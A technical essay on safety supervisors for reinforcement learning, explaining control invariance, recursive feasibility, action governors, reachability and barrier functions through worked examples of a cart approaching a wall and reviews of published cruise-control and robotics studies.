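# Safety supervisors for reinforcement learning built on recursive feasibility and system dynamics

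## Why a learning agent needs a supervisor that looks ahead

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to control a system, such as a car, a robot arm or a battery charger, by trying actions and observing what follows. A safety supervisor, also called a safety filter, shield or action governor, is a module between the agent and the system. It checks each action the agent proposes against a model of how the system behaves. If the action would lead to the violation of a limit, now or later, the supervisor substitutes a different one. Later violations cause most of the difficulty, because a system can reach a state in which it has not yet violated any limit but no action can prevent a violation.

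### Learning by trial and error

Time runs in steps. At each step the agent reads the state, meaning the numbers that describe the system at that moment (for a vehicle, position and speed), and picks an action. The system moves to a new state and the agent receives a number, the reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, which in general assigns to every state a probability distribution over actions. Training adjusts the policy so as to make the sum

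r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + …

as large as possible, where r(t) is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A reinforcement learning agent has to learn which actions are good by trying them. During training it therefore takes actions whose results it cannot yet foresee, for instance by adding random noise to the action its policy recommends. Without this exploration, the agent would keep repeating whatever it happened to do first, but on a physical machine exploration can cause damage. In *Dynamics-Enabled Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Chu and Kalabić (2019) gave trial and error as the main reason why applications to real engineered systems were still rare, and listed overheated batteries, broken robots and car crashes among the possible results. Engineers now do much of the exploring in simulators, where a crash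 damages nothing. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) note in *CRAX* that policies trained in simulators carry over to physical robots in some cases, but simulator training is not enough in the others.

A penalty subtracted from the reward whenever the system breaks a limit enters the agent's data only after the violation has happened. The agent therefore has to break the limit to learn about it, probably more than once, because learning algorithms make small adjustments from many samples. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this criticism of most existing methods and proposes a bonus for staying inside the limits that gradually turns into a penalty as the agent crosses them. This gives the agent some warning, but a large enough reward can still outweigh the lost bonus and the penalty.

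The size of the penalty also matters. According to *CSPO* (2026), a badly tuned penalty produces either an overly cautious policy or violations that never stop. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) measured both effects. The researchers trained a simulated vehicle to follow a path that swings 2.5 metres to either side of a centre line, but required it to stay within 1.8 metres of that line, so the reward conflicted with the limit. They repeated the training ten times and tested each result on 1,000 episodes. With a low penalty, only 1.8% of the test episodes were free of violations. A high penalty eliminated violations but raised the typical sideways tracking error from 0.53 to 1.11 metres. The 1.8-metre limit does not explain the larger error, because an agent with a built-in supervisor also stayed safe in every episode and had an error of 0.53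 metres. On a second task, with a simulated quadrotor under a ceiling, the high penalty kept 99.9% of episodes safe, and the worst violation exceeded the limit by four millimetres. That is a good result, but the researchers learned of it only by running the tests, and the penalty method does not guarantee the same on the next task.

### Limits on average and limits at every step

Many researchers therefore take the limit out of the reward and state it separately. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. Each step now carries a cost c(t), never negative, alongside the reward, and the agent must maximise its expected reward subject to

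E[ c(0) + γ c(1) + γ² c(2) + … ] ≤ d,

where E denotes the average over everything random and d is a budget. Tomilin and colleagues call this the most widely adopted approach in the field and build their benchmark of eight simulated tasks on it. They count a policy as safe when its cost per episode, averaged over 128 test episodes, stays below 25. In one family of tasks the cost is 1 for every step above a speed limit, so a policy could speed on twenty steps of every episode and pass. Even this much proved hard for simple penalties. An agent that subtracted costs from its reward kept within the budget in seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level and in two of eight at the hardest. The only method that met every budget at the two harder levels earned low rewards.

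An average also doesn't show how the harm is spread. If a crash has a cost of 100 and a car crashes in one episode out of a hundred, the expected cost is 1 per episode, far below a budget of 25. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a violation may be rare but catastrophic, and may be unacceptable even during training.

*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that when the budget is zero, limiting the expected total cost is in theory the same as forbidding violations at every step, because costs are never negative. The two still differ in training, because the algorithm has to estimate the expected cost from experience that includes violations, and its initial policy is not guaranteed to meet any budget. In the lane test of Yun and colleagues, two well-known expected-cost algorithms finished training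 with 30.0% and 64.2% safe episodes.

Budgets can still be appropriate. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that strict limits can be impossible to keep, or excessively cautious, when the system is uncertain. A budget is a sensible specification for a warehouse robot that may brush a padded barrier now and then. But keeping the robot from hitting a wall requires a strict constraint, which is a limit on states or actions that must hold at every step, including during the first hour of training.

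### A cart that is doomed before it crashes

A very simple system is enough to show why such a constraint is hard to enforce. A cart runs on a straight track. Its state consists of a position p and a speed v, and the action u is a push or a brake between −1 and 1. At every step

p⁺ = p + v

v⁺ = v + u

where the raised plus marks the value one step later. A wall stands at p = 10, so the constraint is p ≤ 10, and a position of exactly 10 still counts as safe.

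When the cart is at p = 5 with v = 3, it is five units from the wall and within every limit, but it can no longer stop in time. Full braking takes it to positions 8, 10 and 11 over the next three steps. Its position after three steps is 14 + 2u₀ + u₁, where u₀ and u₁ are the first two actions. Neither action can be less than −1, so every sequence of actions takes the cart to at least 11, past the wall at p = 10.

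The mistake happened one step earlier:

| Step | Position | Speed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | |

At step 0 the cart could still have stopped with room to spare, but the push of +1 removed that chance, four steps before the crash. Suppose a naive supervisor checks only whether the next position is at most 10. It approves the push because the next position is 5. At step 1 it would approve any action, because an action changes the speed first and the position only a step later, so the next position is 8 regardless. It has not intervened by step 3, when it finds that every available action leads to 11.

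Yang and colleagues use the term "infeasibility phenomenon" for cases where a controller satisfies all its constraints for a while and then reaches a state where it no longer can. In their emergency-braking task, a controller that planned five steps ahead, with no condition on how its plan should end, kept driving until even its best braking could not prevent a violation. A learning agent failed in the same way after 50 training steps, but after 10,000 its trajectory avoided such states. An agent can therefore learn to avoid states where a violation has become unavoidable, but it is least able to do so early in training, when it explores most wildly.

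### What the supervisor has to preserve

The remedy needs a few exact definitions. Write f(x, u) for the state that follows state x under action u.

A set C of states is *control invariant* if, for every state x in C, some allowed action u keeps the next state f(x, u) in C. A disturbance is anything that moves the next state away from the model's prediction. If disturbances act on the system, then for each x a single u must keep the next state in C under every disturbance the designer has allowed for.

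A *safe set* is a control invariant set in which every constraint holds.

A set must meet both halves of that definition to be safe. The states in which the cart stands still at some p ≤ 10 form a safe set, since the cart stays put with u = 0. The state in which it stands still at p = 12 also forms a control invariant set, but violates the constraint. The set of all states with p ≤ 10 satisfies the constraint but is not control invariant, because it contains p = 5, v = 3, from which a violation is unavoidable. The union of safe sets is also safe, so there is a largest one, called the maximal safe set. Yang and colleagues, who use a different name for this set, prove that it contains exactly the states from which some policy can satisfy the constraints forever.

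*Recursive feasibility* is a property of the problem that the supervisor solves at each step, which is to find an action that passes its test. The problem is feasible in a state if such an action exists, and recursively feasible if a solution now implies a solution at every later step. The naive supervisor's problem is not recursively feasible, because it has solutions at steps 0, 1 and 2 but none at step 3. Suppose the test instead requires the next state to lie in a safe set S that is control invariant. If the cart is in S, some allowed action keeps it there, by the definition of control invariance, so the problem has a solution. Executing any solution keeps the cart in S, so the same argument applies at every later step.

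The argument works for any action that passes the test, as it must for a learning agent. Yang and colleagues distinguish two notions of when a problem stays solvable. In the weaker one, which comes from control theory, it stays solvable provided that the controller always executes the optimal solution. In the stronger one, it stays solvable after any solution. A supervisor needs the stronger one because it does not choose the agent's proposals, and an exploring agent may propose anything.

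Recursive feasibility is easy to confuse with satisfying the constraints now and with stability. The doomed cart satisfies its constraint now but cannot avoid violating it later. Stability means that the state stays near a resting point and, in the stronger version, settles there. A cart that rolls away from the wall forever at constant speed satisfies its constraint but never settles. Conversely, a controller may bring the cart to rest at p = 9 from every starting state and still let it swing out to p = 11, past the wall, on the way. Recursive feasibility does not guarantee safety by itself, because a supervisor that approves everything always has a solution. The supervisor's test must also include the true constraint, and the system must start in a state where the problem has a solution.

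### Model, test, replacement

In the ordinary reinforcement learning loop, the agent's action goes straight to the system. With a supervisor, the agent only proposes an action. The supervisor receives the same state as the agent, checks the proposed action and sends the system an executed action, which may differ from the proposal. In the design by Li, Chu and Kalabić, the supervisor also sends the agent a penalty for unsafe proposals. Almost any learning algorithm can be used, because the supervisor doesn't need information about how the agent chose the action.

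The supervisor has three parts. A dynamics model predicts the next state from the present state and the proposed action. A test decides whether a safe continuation exists from the predicted state. A replacement rule supplies another action when the test fails, and a common rule is projection, which picks the nearest action that passes:

minimise (u − u_agent)² subject to f(x, u) being in S.

If the cart is at p = 3, v = 2 and the agent proposes u = +1, the model predicts p = 5, v = 3. The action fails the test because even full braking from there ends at p = 11. The supervisor instead applies u = 2/3, the nearest action that passes. This leads to p = 5, v = 8/3, and full braking from there takes the cart to 7⅔, then 9⅓, then exactly 10, by which time it is already rolling backwards. If the agent had proposed u = 0.5, the supervisor would have left the action unchanged.

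Designs differ mostly in how they carry out the test. Some compute the safe set before training and look up the answer. Others search at every step for a plan that leads back to a small set of states known to be safe, so they never compute the larger safe set explicitly. Schoellig and colleagues classify both as safety filters, and both rely on an invariant set to guarantee safety for all future time.

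### From set invariance to a supervised learner

Control theorists studied invariant sets long before anyone used them to protect learning agents. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, studied how feedback can keep the state of an uncertain system in a specified region despite disturbances. Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, extended the question to all future time. His analysis requires only the set of values the disturbances can take, not their probabilities. He called a region "infinitely reachable" if a controller can keep the state inside forever from at least one starting state, and "strongly reachable" if a controller can do so from every starting state in the region. Strong reachability is now called control invariance. The cart's region p ≤ 10 is infinitely reachable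 but not strongly reachable. Bertsekas proved that a region is infinitely reachable exactly when it contains a strongly reachable set, that a largest such set then exists, and that a recursion that trims the region step by step finds it under suitable conditions.

He also remarked that the solution is a collection of control laws, all of which keep the state inside, and that a designer may choose among them for other merits, such as linearity. A learning agent under a supervisor uses the same freedom to choose by reward.

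In 1991 Elmer Gilbert and Kok Tin Tan developed the theory of maximal output admissible sets. For a system with a fixed controller, this set contains every starting state from which the controller will satisfy all the constraints indefinitely. In the same period, control theorists began using invariant sets in model predictive control, where the controller plans a fixed number of steps, executes the first action and then plans again from the new state. A plan of finite length can end in a doomed state, as happened with the five-step braking controller. Control theorists dealt with this by requiring every plan to end in an invariant set. *Constrained model predictive control* (Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues, 2000) surveyed the resulting theory.

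In *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kalabić and Chu (2018) used knowledge of the system and recursive-feasibility techniques to construct a constraint-admissible set of this kind, which determines what a learning agent may try in its current state. The supervisor corrected exploratory actions that fell outside the set, and the agent received a penalty for each correction. The penalty therefore came when the supervisor stopped a proposed action, rather than after a crash, as an ordinary penalty would. Their example was adaptive cruise control, in which a car adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead. The agent improved a nonlinear measure of fuel economy without violating the constraints, and the supervisor gradually stopped intervening as the agent learned the limits. This suggests that the penalty works, but it is weaker evidence that the agent can do without the supervisor, which may still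 need to intervene in traffic the agent has never met.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* (2021) classifies the method as a combination of reinforcement learning and the reference governor, an older device that adjusts the target given to an existing controller so that the constraints hold. The three researchers soon called their 2018 paper preliminary, and they built a less conservative set for their 2019 study of a car's suspension.

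## Computing the set of safe states before training

A supervisor that tests whether the next state lies in a safe set needs that set before the agent takes its first action. If the system has a linear model, an engineer can compute the set from the model, the constraints and a bound on the disturbances. The computation starts with the states that already violate a constraint, then adds every state from which a violation is unavoidable within one step, then within two steps, and so on. The remaining states form the maximal safe set.

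### Model, constraints and disturbance

A linear model has the form

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + Ew,

where x is the state, u the action and w the disturbance. The matrices A, B and E hold the numbers by which each of them affects the next state. With a disturbance on its speed, the cart from the previous section obeys

p⁺ = p + v

v⁺ = v + u + w.

The designer has to specify a set W that contains every value the disturbance can take. For the cart, W could be the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, to allow for gusts of wind and a track that is not quite level. As in Bertsekas's analysis, only the bounds on the disturbance matter, not how likely each value is.

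Constraints are linear inequalities, such as p ≤ 10. A polytope is a region enclosed by a finite number of these inequalities. An obstacle is harder to handle than a wall because the robot must stay outside a polytope, and the region outside is not convex, since the straight line between two permitted positions may pass through the obstacle. According to *Dynamically Feasible Planning and Control in Complex Environments* (2026), reference governors usually assume convex limits. The supervisor described next avoids that assumption by representing the unsafe states as a union of polytopes, called X₀.

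The disturbance can also stand for whatever the linear model leaves out. In *Safe Control and Learning Using Generalized Action Governor*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) add a push of sin(10p) to the speed in the cart's equations and treat it as an unknown disturbance between −1 and 1. This ignores the push's dependence on position, so the supervisor will be more cautious than necessary, but the bound is correct and the linear methods still apply. If the bound were wrong, the guarantee would be void. Designers who lack a trustworthy model can estimate the safe states from data, as Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) do in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, but the guarantee then holds only with a certain probability.

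### Unrecoverable sets

Li, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Action Governor for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Non-Convex Constraints*, introduced the backward computation for a supervisor they called the Action Governor. Without disturbances, their recursion is

X_k = X₀ ∪ { x : Ax + Bu lies in X_{k−1} for every allowed u }.

They call these the unrecoverable sets and prove by induction that a state lies in X_k exactly when no choice of k actions can keep the system out of X₀ over the next k steps. Each set contains the one before it.

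For the cart, X₀ is the region p > 10. The next position is p + v whatever the agent does, so X₁ adds the states with p + v > 10. The position two steps ahead is p + 2v + u, which the agent can make no smaller than p + 2v − 1, so X₂ adds the states with p + 2v > 11. X₃ adds those with p + 3v > 13. The doomed state p = 5, v = 3 has p + 2v = 11 and p + 3v = 14, so it first appears in X₃, which matches the crash three steps later.

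Continuing in this way, a state is safe if

p + nv − n(n−1)/2 ≤ 10 for every n = 0, 1, 2, …

The left side is the position after n steps of full braking, which is largest when the cart stops. A cart that brakes fully from a whole-number speed v covers v + (v−1) + … + 1 = v(v+1)/2 before it stops, so the state is safe when p + v(v+1)/2 is at most 10.

The short formula is slightly wrong for speeds between whole numbers. For example, when p = 3 and v = 2, the next position is 5 and the next speed is 2 + u. The formula allows u = 0.70, but full braking from the resulting state takes the cart about 0.1 past the wall. The inequality for n = 3, which is 5 + 3(2 + u) − 3 ≤ 10, gives the limit of 2/3 found in the previous section. A supervisor should therefore store the inequalities instead of the formula.

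### Adding the disturbance

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* extends the recursion to systems with disturbances. A state is now unrecoverable if, for every action, some disturbance leads to a state that is already unrecoverable. The agent must choose its action without knowing the disturbance.

Two operations on sets make this computable. The *Minkowski sum* of two sets P and Q, written P ⊕ Q, contains every result of adding a member of Q to a member of P. The *Pontryagin difference* P ∼ Q contains the points that stay in P whichever member of Q one adds to them. For intervals, the sum of [0, 10] and [−0.5, 0.5] is [−0.5, 10.5], and the Pontryagin difference is [0.5, 9.5]. With this notation the recursion becomes

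X_k = X₀ ∪ { x : Ax ∈ (X_{k−1} ⊕ (−EW)) ∼ BU },

where U is the set of allowed actions, BU the set of changes they can make to the next state, and −EW the set of changes the disturbance can make, with the sign reversed.

Each step of the recursion consists of three operations. As a numerical example, the cart's second step starts from X₁, with its condition p + v > 10.

1. The Minkowski sum enlarges the bad region by whatever the disturbance can contribute. A push of 0.5 on the speed can carry a state into the region from p + v > 9.5.
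2. The Pontryagin difference removes the states that some action can rescue. Full braking lowers the speed by 1, so only states with p + v > 10.5 remain.
3. These are conditions on Ax, the state the cart would reach if neither the agent nor the disturbance did anything. Its position is p + v and its speed is v, so in terms of the present state the condition is p + 2v > 10.5.

The disturbance has moved the boundary from 11 to 10.5. Its effect grows with the number of steps, because it can cancel half of the braking every time:

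| Steps ahead | Unrecoverable without disturbance | Unrecoverable with disturbance up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | p > 10 | p > 10 |
| 1 | p + v > 10 | p + v > 10 |
| 2 | p + 2v > 11 | p + 2v > 10.5 |
| 3 | p + 3v > 13 | p + 3v > 11.5 |
| 4 | p + 4v > 16 | p + 4v > 13 |

In the worst case, full braking now lowers the speed by only 0.5 per step. For speeds that are multiples of 0.5, the stopping distance becomes v + (v − 0.5) + … + 0.5 = v(v + 0.5). It rises from 3 to 5 at speed 2, and from 6 to 10.5 at speed 3. If the disturbance could reach 1, it could cancel the brakes completely, and the cart would be in a safe state only when at rest or moving away from the wall.

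### Choosing the executed action

Once the set S of safe states is available, the supervisor executes the nearest safe action, as before, but the next state must now lie in S under every disturbance:

Ax + Bu + Ew ∈ S for every w in W.

The condition is equivalent to Ax + Bu ∈ S ∼ EW, so the supervisor can subtract EW from S once, before training. It then only has to check whether the predicted state Ax + Bu is in the resulting set, without trying every disturbance.

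At p = 3, v = 2 the next position is 5. With the disturbance, a cart at position 5 is safe at speeds up to 2, since 2 × 2.5 = 5. The next speed could be as high as 2 + u + 0.5, so the agent must brake by at least 1/2 (u ≤ −1/2). If it proposes to coast, the supervisor applies the brake. Without a disturbance, the agent could accelerate at up to 2/3 from the same state.

Obstacles make this problem harder because the next state must lie outside every polytope in the list, which means on the outer side of at least one face of each. The supervisor uses a binary variable for each face to record which one it relies on. This makes the problem a mixed-integer quadratic programme, whose solution time can rise steeply with the number of faces. Li and colleagues offer a method that needs less computation for systems that have a backup controller. It searches along the line between the backup action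 and the proposed action, halving the interval each time, and executes the last action that passed the test. In simulation, a robot with this supervisor got round a diamond-shaped obstacle on its way to a target, using a backup controller that only pushed it away from the obstacle. The method may not find the safe action nearest to the proposed one, and its guarantee holds only if the backup action passes the test in every state of the set.

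They also compared the Action Governor with a reference governor, which adjusts only a controller's target. In their cruise-control simulation, a car started 18 metres behind another, closing at 4 m/s, and had to settle at a gap of 2.5 metres without ever coming within 2 metres. The Action Governor let the car move in a strictly larger region, and the car settled sooner. A reference governor that holds its target constant over the prediction can use only the manoeuvres its fixed controller would produce, whereas the Action Governor allows any sequence of actions. Since the controller is not part of the computation, the set also doesn't have to be recomputed when a learning agent changes its policy, however often that happens.

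### An early test in cruise control

In 2021 the Robust Action Governor supervised a learning agent in simulated traffic. Every 0.5 seconds, the agent set its car's acceleration to a value between −3 and 3 m/s². The constraint required the headway to stay between 1 and 2 seconds, and the agent earned the most reward at 1.5 seconds. Headway is the gap to the car in front divided by the speed of the agent's car, with speeds below 5 m/s counted as 5. The disturbance was the acceleration of the car in front, up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction.

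Before training, the policy aimed for a headway of 2.5 seconds, outside the permitted range. Without a supervisor, the agent violated the constraint often at first and occasionally even after training. With the supervisor, it committed no violations during training in any of 20 runs, and it learned faster because its headway varied less. Solving the supervisor's problem took about 30 milliseconds on a desktop computer, a small part of each half-second step.

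The result shows that the method could run in real time on a system with three state variables. It is weaker evidence that the method is safe on the road. The researchers took both the bound of 1.5 m/s² and the movements of the car in front from the same standard record of city driving, so the simulation never broke the assumption behind the guarantee. A driver making an emergency stop brakes several times harder than that bound.

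The researchers also stopped the recursion at k = 10, although the proof that a solution always exists requires the limit as k goes to infinity. They describe the finite set as an approximation with k "sufficiently large". Whether ten steps were enough matters because the approximation can include unsafe states if the recursion stops too early.

### What happens if the recursion stops early

The unrecoverable sets grow with k, so stopping early leaves some unrecoverable states in the set that the supervisor treats as safe. Suppose the cart's designer stops at k = 2. The supervisor then accepts any next state with p ≤ 10, p + v ≤ 10 and p + 2v ≤ 11. At p = 3, v = 2, it approves the push of +1 because the next state, p = 5, v = 3, has p + 2v = 11. One step later, the position will be 8 and the speed 3 + u, so the test requires 8 + 2(3 + u) ≤ 11, or u ≤ −1.5. The brakes only reach −1, so the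 supervisor's problem has no solution and the cart will hit the wall.

The supervisor cannot always renew its k-step guarantee at the next step, as the example shows. From a state outside X_k, some action leads to a state outside X_{k−1}, but there may be no action that leads to a state outside X_k. In *Robust Action Governor for Uncertain Piecewise Affine Systems with Non-convex Constraints*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) therefore prove only that a state in the k-step set can stay safe for k steps. In the cruise-control study, k steps covered five seconds, while each simulated drive lasted thirty.

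The guarantee extends to all time if the recursion has converged. The usual check is whether two consecutive sets are equal, because every later set is then the same. The cart's recursion never converges if its speed has no limit, since each new inequality excludes some states at higher speeds. With a speed limit of 4, it converges at k = 4 because the fifth inequality, p + 5v > 20, excludes only states that the fourth already excludes. Li and colleagues prove a slightly weaker condition, which requires the sets to agree only on a region that contains every state the system can reach.

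The cruise-control paper does not include such a check. There is some physical reason to think that ten steps were enough in ordinary traffic. The agent's car can brake at 3 m/s² and the car in front at no more than 1.5 m/s², so full braking removes at least 0.75 m/s of closing speed per step, or 7.5 m/s in ten steps. This estimate is not a proof, even when combined with the violation-free runs. The 2022 paper used k = 60 with steps of 0.1 seconds to land a moving mass softly, and found no violations in 500 simulations with random disturbances. Random disturbances seldom push in the worst direction many times in a row, so these runs are also weak evidence about rare sequences. In a separate simulation, the disturbance always pushed in the direction of motion, and the supervisor still kept the system within its limits.

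Some recursions do not converge in a finite number of steps, even when every constraint is bounded. Rungger and Tabuada (2016), in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*, give a system with two state variables in which the lower limit on one of them starts at 26, then rises to 26⅓, 26 4⁄9 and so on, approaching 26.5 without reaching it. Whenever the designer stops the recursion, the set still contains a thin strip of unsafe states.

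Rungger and Tabuada run the recursion against a slightly larger disturbance than the real one. Let R_i be the set of states still considered safe after i steps, and let ρ be the extra disturbance. The computation stops when R_i fits inside R_{i+1} enlarged by ρ, which always happens after finitely many steps. From any state in R_{i+1}, some action keeps the next state inside R_i with a margin of ρ. The next state with its margin therefore lies inside R_{i+1} enlarged by ρ. Removing ρ from both sides puts the next state in R_{i+1}, so R_{i+1} is control invariant, though somewhat smaller than the maximal safe set. Rungger and Tabuada also apply the argument to non-convex sets, but there the step that removes ρ can fail. If the set has a hole narrower than the margin, enlarging the set fills the hole, and the next state may lie in it. A designer working with obstacles should therefore check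 directly that every state in the final set has an action that keeps it there.

Another approach expands a set of states known to be safe. If there is no disturbance, the designer can start with a resting point and repeatedly add the states from which the system can reach the current set in one step without violating a constraint. Every set in this sequence is control invariant, so the computation can stop at any time. Stopping early makes the supervisor too cautious, whereas stopping the backward recursion early would make it unsafe.

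Even with infinitely many steps, the proof needs one more condition. For each k there may be an action that keeps the next state outside X_k, but the supervisor needs a single action that does so for every k. The 2020 paper uses a lemma about arbitrary action sets to show that such an action exists, but the lemma does not hold in general. For example, if X_k contains all numbers below k and the actions are unlimited, every possible next state lies in some X_k, although no single X_k contains them all. The conclusion holds when the actions are bounded and the unsafe regions exclude their own boundary, as in that paper's examples. The 2022 paper states the missing condition and proves that it holds if the sets of permitted state–action pairs are closed and bounded from some step on.

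### Starting from a controller that already works

Fang and colleagues avoid the recursion over all possible actions. Their Generalized Action Governor, in a version revised in 2026, starts from an ordinary controller that can bring the system to rest at a target q. For the cart they use

u = −0.2054(p − q) − 0.7835v.

This controller's purpose is to supply a set of states from which a safe continuation certainly exists. It does not need to respect the constraints or be good at the agent's task.

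That set is Gilbert and Tan's maximal output-admissible set, here a set of pairs of a state and a target. A pair is admissible if the controller, with the target held constant, satisfies all constraints forever under every disturbance. To compute the set, the designer writes the state after t steps as a linear function of the starting state and the target. Each constraint at step t then becomes a linear inequality in those two quantities, which a Pontryagin difference tightens to allow for the largest combined effect of t disturbances. Because the controller is stable, the effect of the starting state dies away, and after a finite number of steps the later inequalities follow from the earlier ones, provided there is a small margin between the resting point and the limits. The calculation doesn't involve choosing actions, so it scales to larger systems much better than the recursion. For linear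 models, however, it works only with convex constraints.

During operation, the supervisor accepts an action if it satisfies the constraints now and if, for every disturbance, the next state forms an admissible pair with some target. This test ensures recursive feasibility. If the executed action passed it, some target q forms an admissible pair with the new state. The action that the ordinary controller would take for q satisfies the constraints, because the pair is admissible, and leads to a state that forms an admissible pair with the same q. This action therefore passes the test at the new step, so the supervisor's problem has at least one solution.

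The resulting safe set is usually smaller than the maximal one, since the ordinary controller may not brake as hard as the system allows. At p = 3, v = 2, without a disturbance, the largest action that leads to an admissible state is about 0.47, for a target near 9.54, compared with 2/3 under the maximal safe set. After an action of 2/3, the cart stays safe only if it brakes fully at every step, but the linear controller brakes less as the cart slows down.

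Fang and colleagues report a simulation in which the cart starts at p = 14 with v = 6 and the supervisor keeps it within every limit, including p ≤ 20 and actions between −6 and 6. At least one of the printed numbers must be wrong. The position after two steps is 26 + u + w, so full braking (u = −6) leaves 20 + w. Their formula for the push gives w = sin(140), or about 0.98, so the cart would pass the limit whatever the supervisor did. The proof is unaffected because it applies only if the problem has a solution at the start, but this run cannot count as a demonstration.

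The set in the Generalized Action Governor only has to be *returnable*, not invariant. The controller may take the system out of a returnable set as long as it always brings the system back in finite time and satisfies every constraint along the way. For example, suppose the controller brakes fully until the cart rests, and the set consists of all resting states with p ≤ 10 and the single moving state p = 0, v = 3. From that moving state, the cart passes through p = 3, v = 2 and p = 5, v = 1 before it rests at p = 6. The two intermediate states satisfy the constraint but are outside the set.

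With a returnable set, the supervisor's problem may have no solution for a few steps. During that time, the supervisor ignores the agent and applies the ordinary controller with the last target it chose. Recursive feasibility is lost, but the constraints still hold at every step because the controller satisfies them from any state in the set. Returnability ensures that the agent eventually gets control back, and the proof of safety does not use it.

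The weaker requirement helps when an invariant set is hard to find or takes too much memory. It also permits a simple algorithm for systems with finitely many states. The algorithm starts with pairs of resting states and targets that are known to be safe, and adds any pair from which the controller leads to the collection under every disturbance. Fang and colleagues tried it on a grid for the cart and obtained nearly the same set as with the linear method. The grid had a spacing of 0.5 in position, speed and target, which gave about 520,000 pairs for a system with only two state variables. The algorithm rounded each next state to the nearest grid point, so a guarantee for the real cart would have to count this rounding error as part of the disturbance.

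### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability and control barrier functions

Two other methods are common for nonlinear systems, and both describe the safe set by the sign of a function. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes a value V(x) for each state, which is the smallest margin to the constraint that will occur in the future if the agent acts as well as possible and the disturbance is as bad as possible. If g(x) is the present margin, V satisfies

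V(x) = min { g(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }.

The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the maximal safe set. For the undisturbed cart, V is 4 at p = 3, v = 2, because the best possible stop leaves it 4 units from the wall. At p = 5, v = 3 it is −1, the distance by which the cart must overshoot. (In continuous time the equation for V becomes a partial differential equation, from which the method takes its name.)

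The usual algorithm stores V on a grid. The result is close to the true safe set for almost any dynamics, but it takes a great deal of computation. With 100 grid points per state variable, the cart needs 10,000 values and a system with six state variables needs a trillion. Schoellig and colleagues note that this exponential growth has led researchers to approximate V, often with learned functions. Most of the computation happens before training, and looking up the stored values afterwards takes little.

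A *control barrier function* b(x) also has a safe set of the form b(x) ≥ 0, but the designer proposes the function and then proves that it works. In discrete time the supervisor requires

b(f(x, u)) − b(x) ≥ −α(b(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 and α(r) ≤ r. This limits how fast the margin may shrink. If b(x) is at least zero now, it stays so, provided that an allowed action satisfying the condition always exists.

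The cart has a neat barrier function without a disturbance:

b = 10 − p − (v + ½)²/2.

Under full braking the margin stays the same, so while the cart moves towards the wall there is always an action that satisfies the condition. One formula replaces the list of inequalities, and near the states that matter it limits the action only slightly more than the maximal safe set does. With α(r) = r, the largest action at p = 3, v = 2 is 0.662, compared with 0.667 for the maximal safe set. Elsewhere the set is too small, and excludes a cart at rest at p = 9.9 and some states in which the cart is moving rapidly away from the wall. The choice of α has a larger effect. With α(r) = r/2 the margin may at most halve in one step, and the limit on the action at p = 3, v = 2 falls to about −0.03, so the agent can no longer accelerate there.

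| Method | What the designer computes | Size of the safe set | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Action Governor | Polytopes of unrecoverable states | Maximal after convergence, too large before | In the worst case exponentially with the number of recursion steps |
| Generalized Action Governor, linear version | Inequalities under a fixed controller | Usually smaller than maximal | Slowly, but constraints must be convex |
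| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | A value for each grid point | Close to maximal | Exponentially with the number of state variables |
| Control barrier function | One function and a proof | Usually smaller than maximal | No grid, but a valid function may be hard to find |

The number of polytope faces grows exponentially in the worst case, but it did not when Rungger and Tabuada ran the backward recursion for a rotorcraft with four state variables and up to ten obstacles.

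The main danger with barrier functions is choosing one that looks reasonable but ignores the limits on the actions. The distance to the wall, 10 − p, is not enough by itself, because the action does not affect the next position. A common correction applies the condition twice to look two steps ahead. With α(r) = r, this gives u ≤ 10 − p − 2v. At p = 3, v = 2, the supervisor then allows the push of +1. At the next state, p = 5, v = 3, it applies full braking. The cart then reaches p = 8, v = 2, where the condition requires u ≤ −2, but the brakes can deliver only −1. A smaller α would have made the cart brake earlier, but the designer would still have to prove that the brakes suffice in every state of the set. Fang and colleagues make the same criticism of discrete-time barrier functions in general. With limits on both states and actions, the supervisor's problem can become infeasible unless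 the designer has proved recursive feasibility separately.

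## Searching for a backup plan at every step

A supervisor doesn't need a stored description of the safe set if it can find a backup plan at each step. A backup plan is a short sequence of actions that begins with the proposed action, violates no constraint, and ends in a state that is easy to keep safe, such as standstill. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, called this kind of supervisor a predictive safety filter. Their full version, which they tested on a simulated pendulum, allows for uncertain models learned from data, but the mechanism is easier to follow when the model is exact.

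### The optimisation problem

The designer chooses a horizon N, the number of steps the supervisor plans ahead, and a terminal set T, in which every plan must end. At each step, the supervisor reads the state x and the proposed action u_agent, and looks for actions u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} that

minimise ‖u₀ − u_agent‖

subject to

x₀ = x

x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i) for i = 0, …, N−1

u_i ∈ U for i = 0, …, N−1

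x_i satisfies every constraint, for i = 0, …, N−1

x_N ∈ T.

The objective compares only the first planned action with the proposal. The next two lines start the plan at the current state and make it follow the dynamics model. The plan must also stay within the limits on actions and states, and the last line requires it to end in the terminal set T. For the cart, T can be the set of resting states with p ≤ 10.

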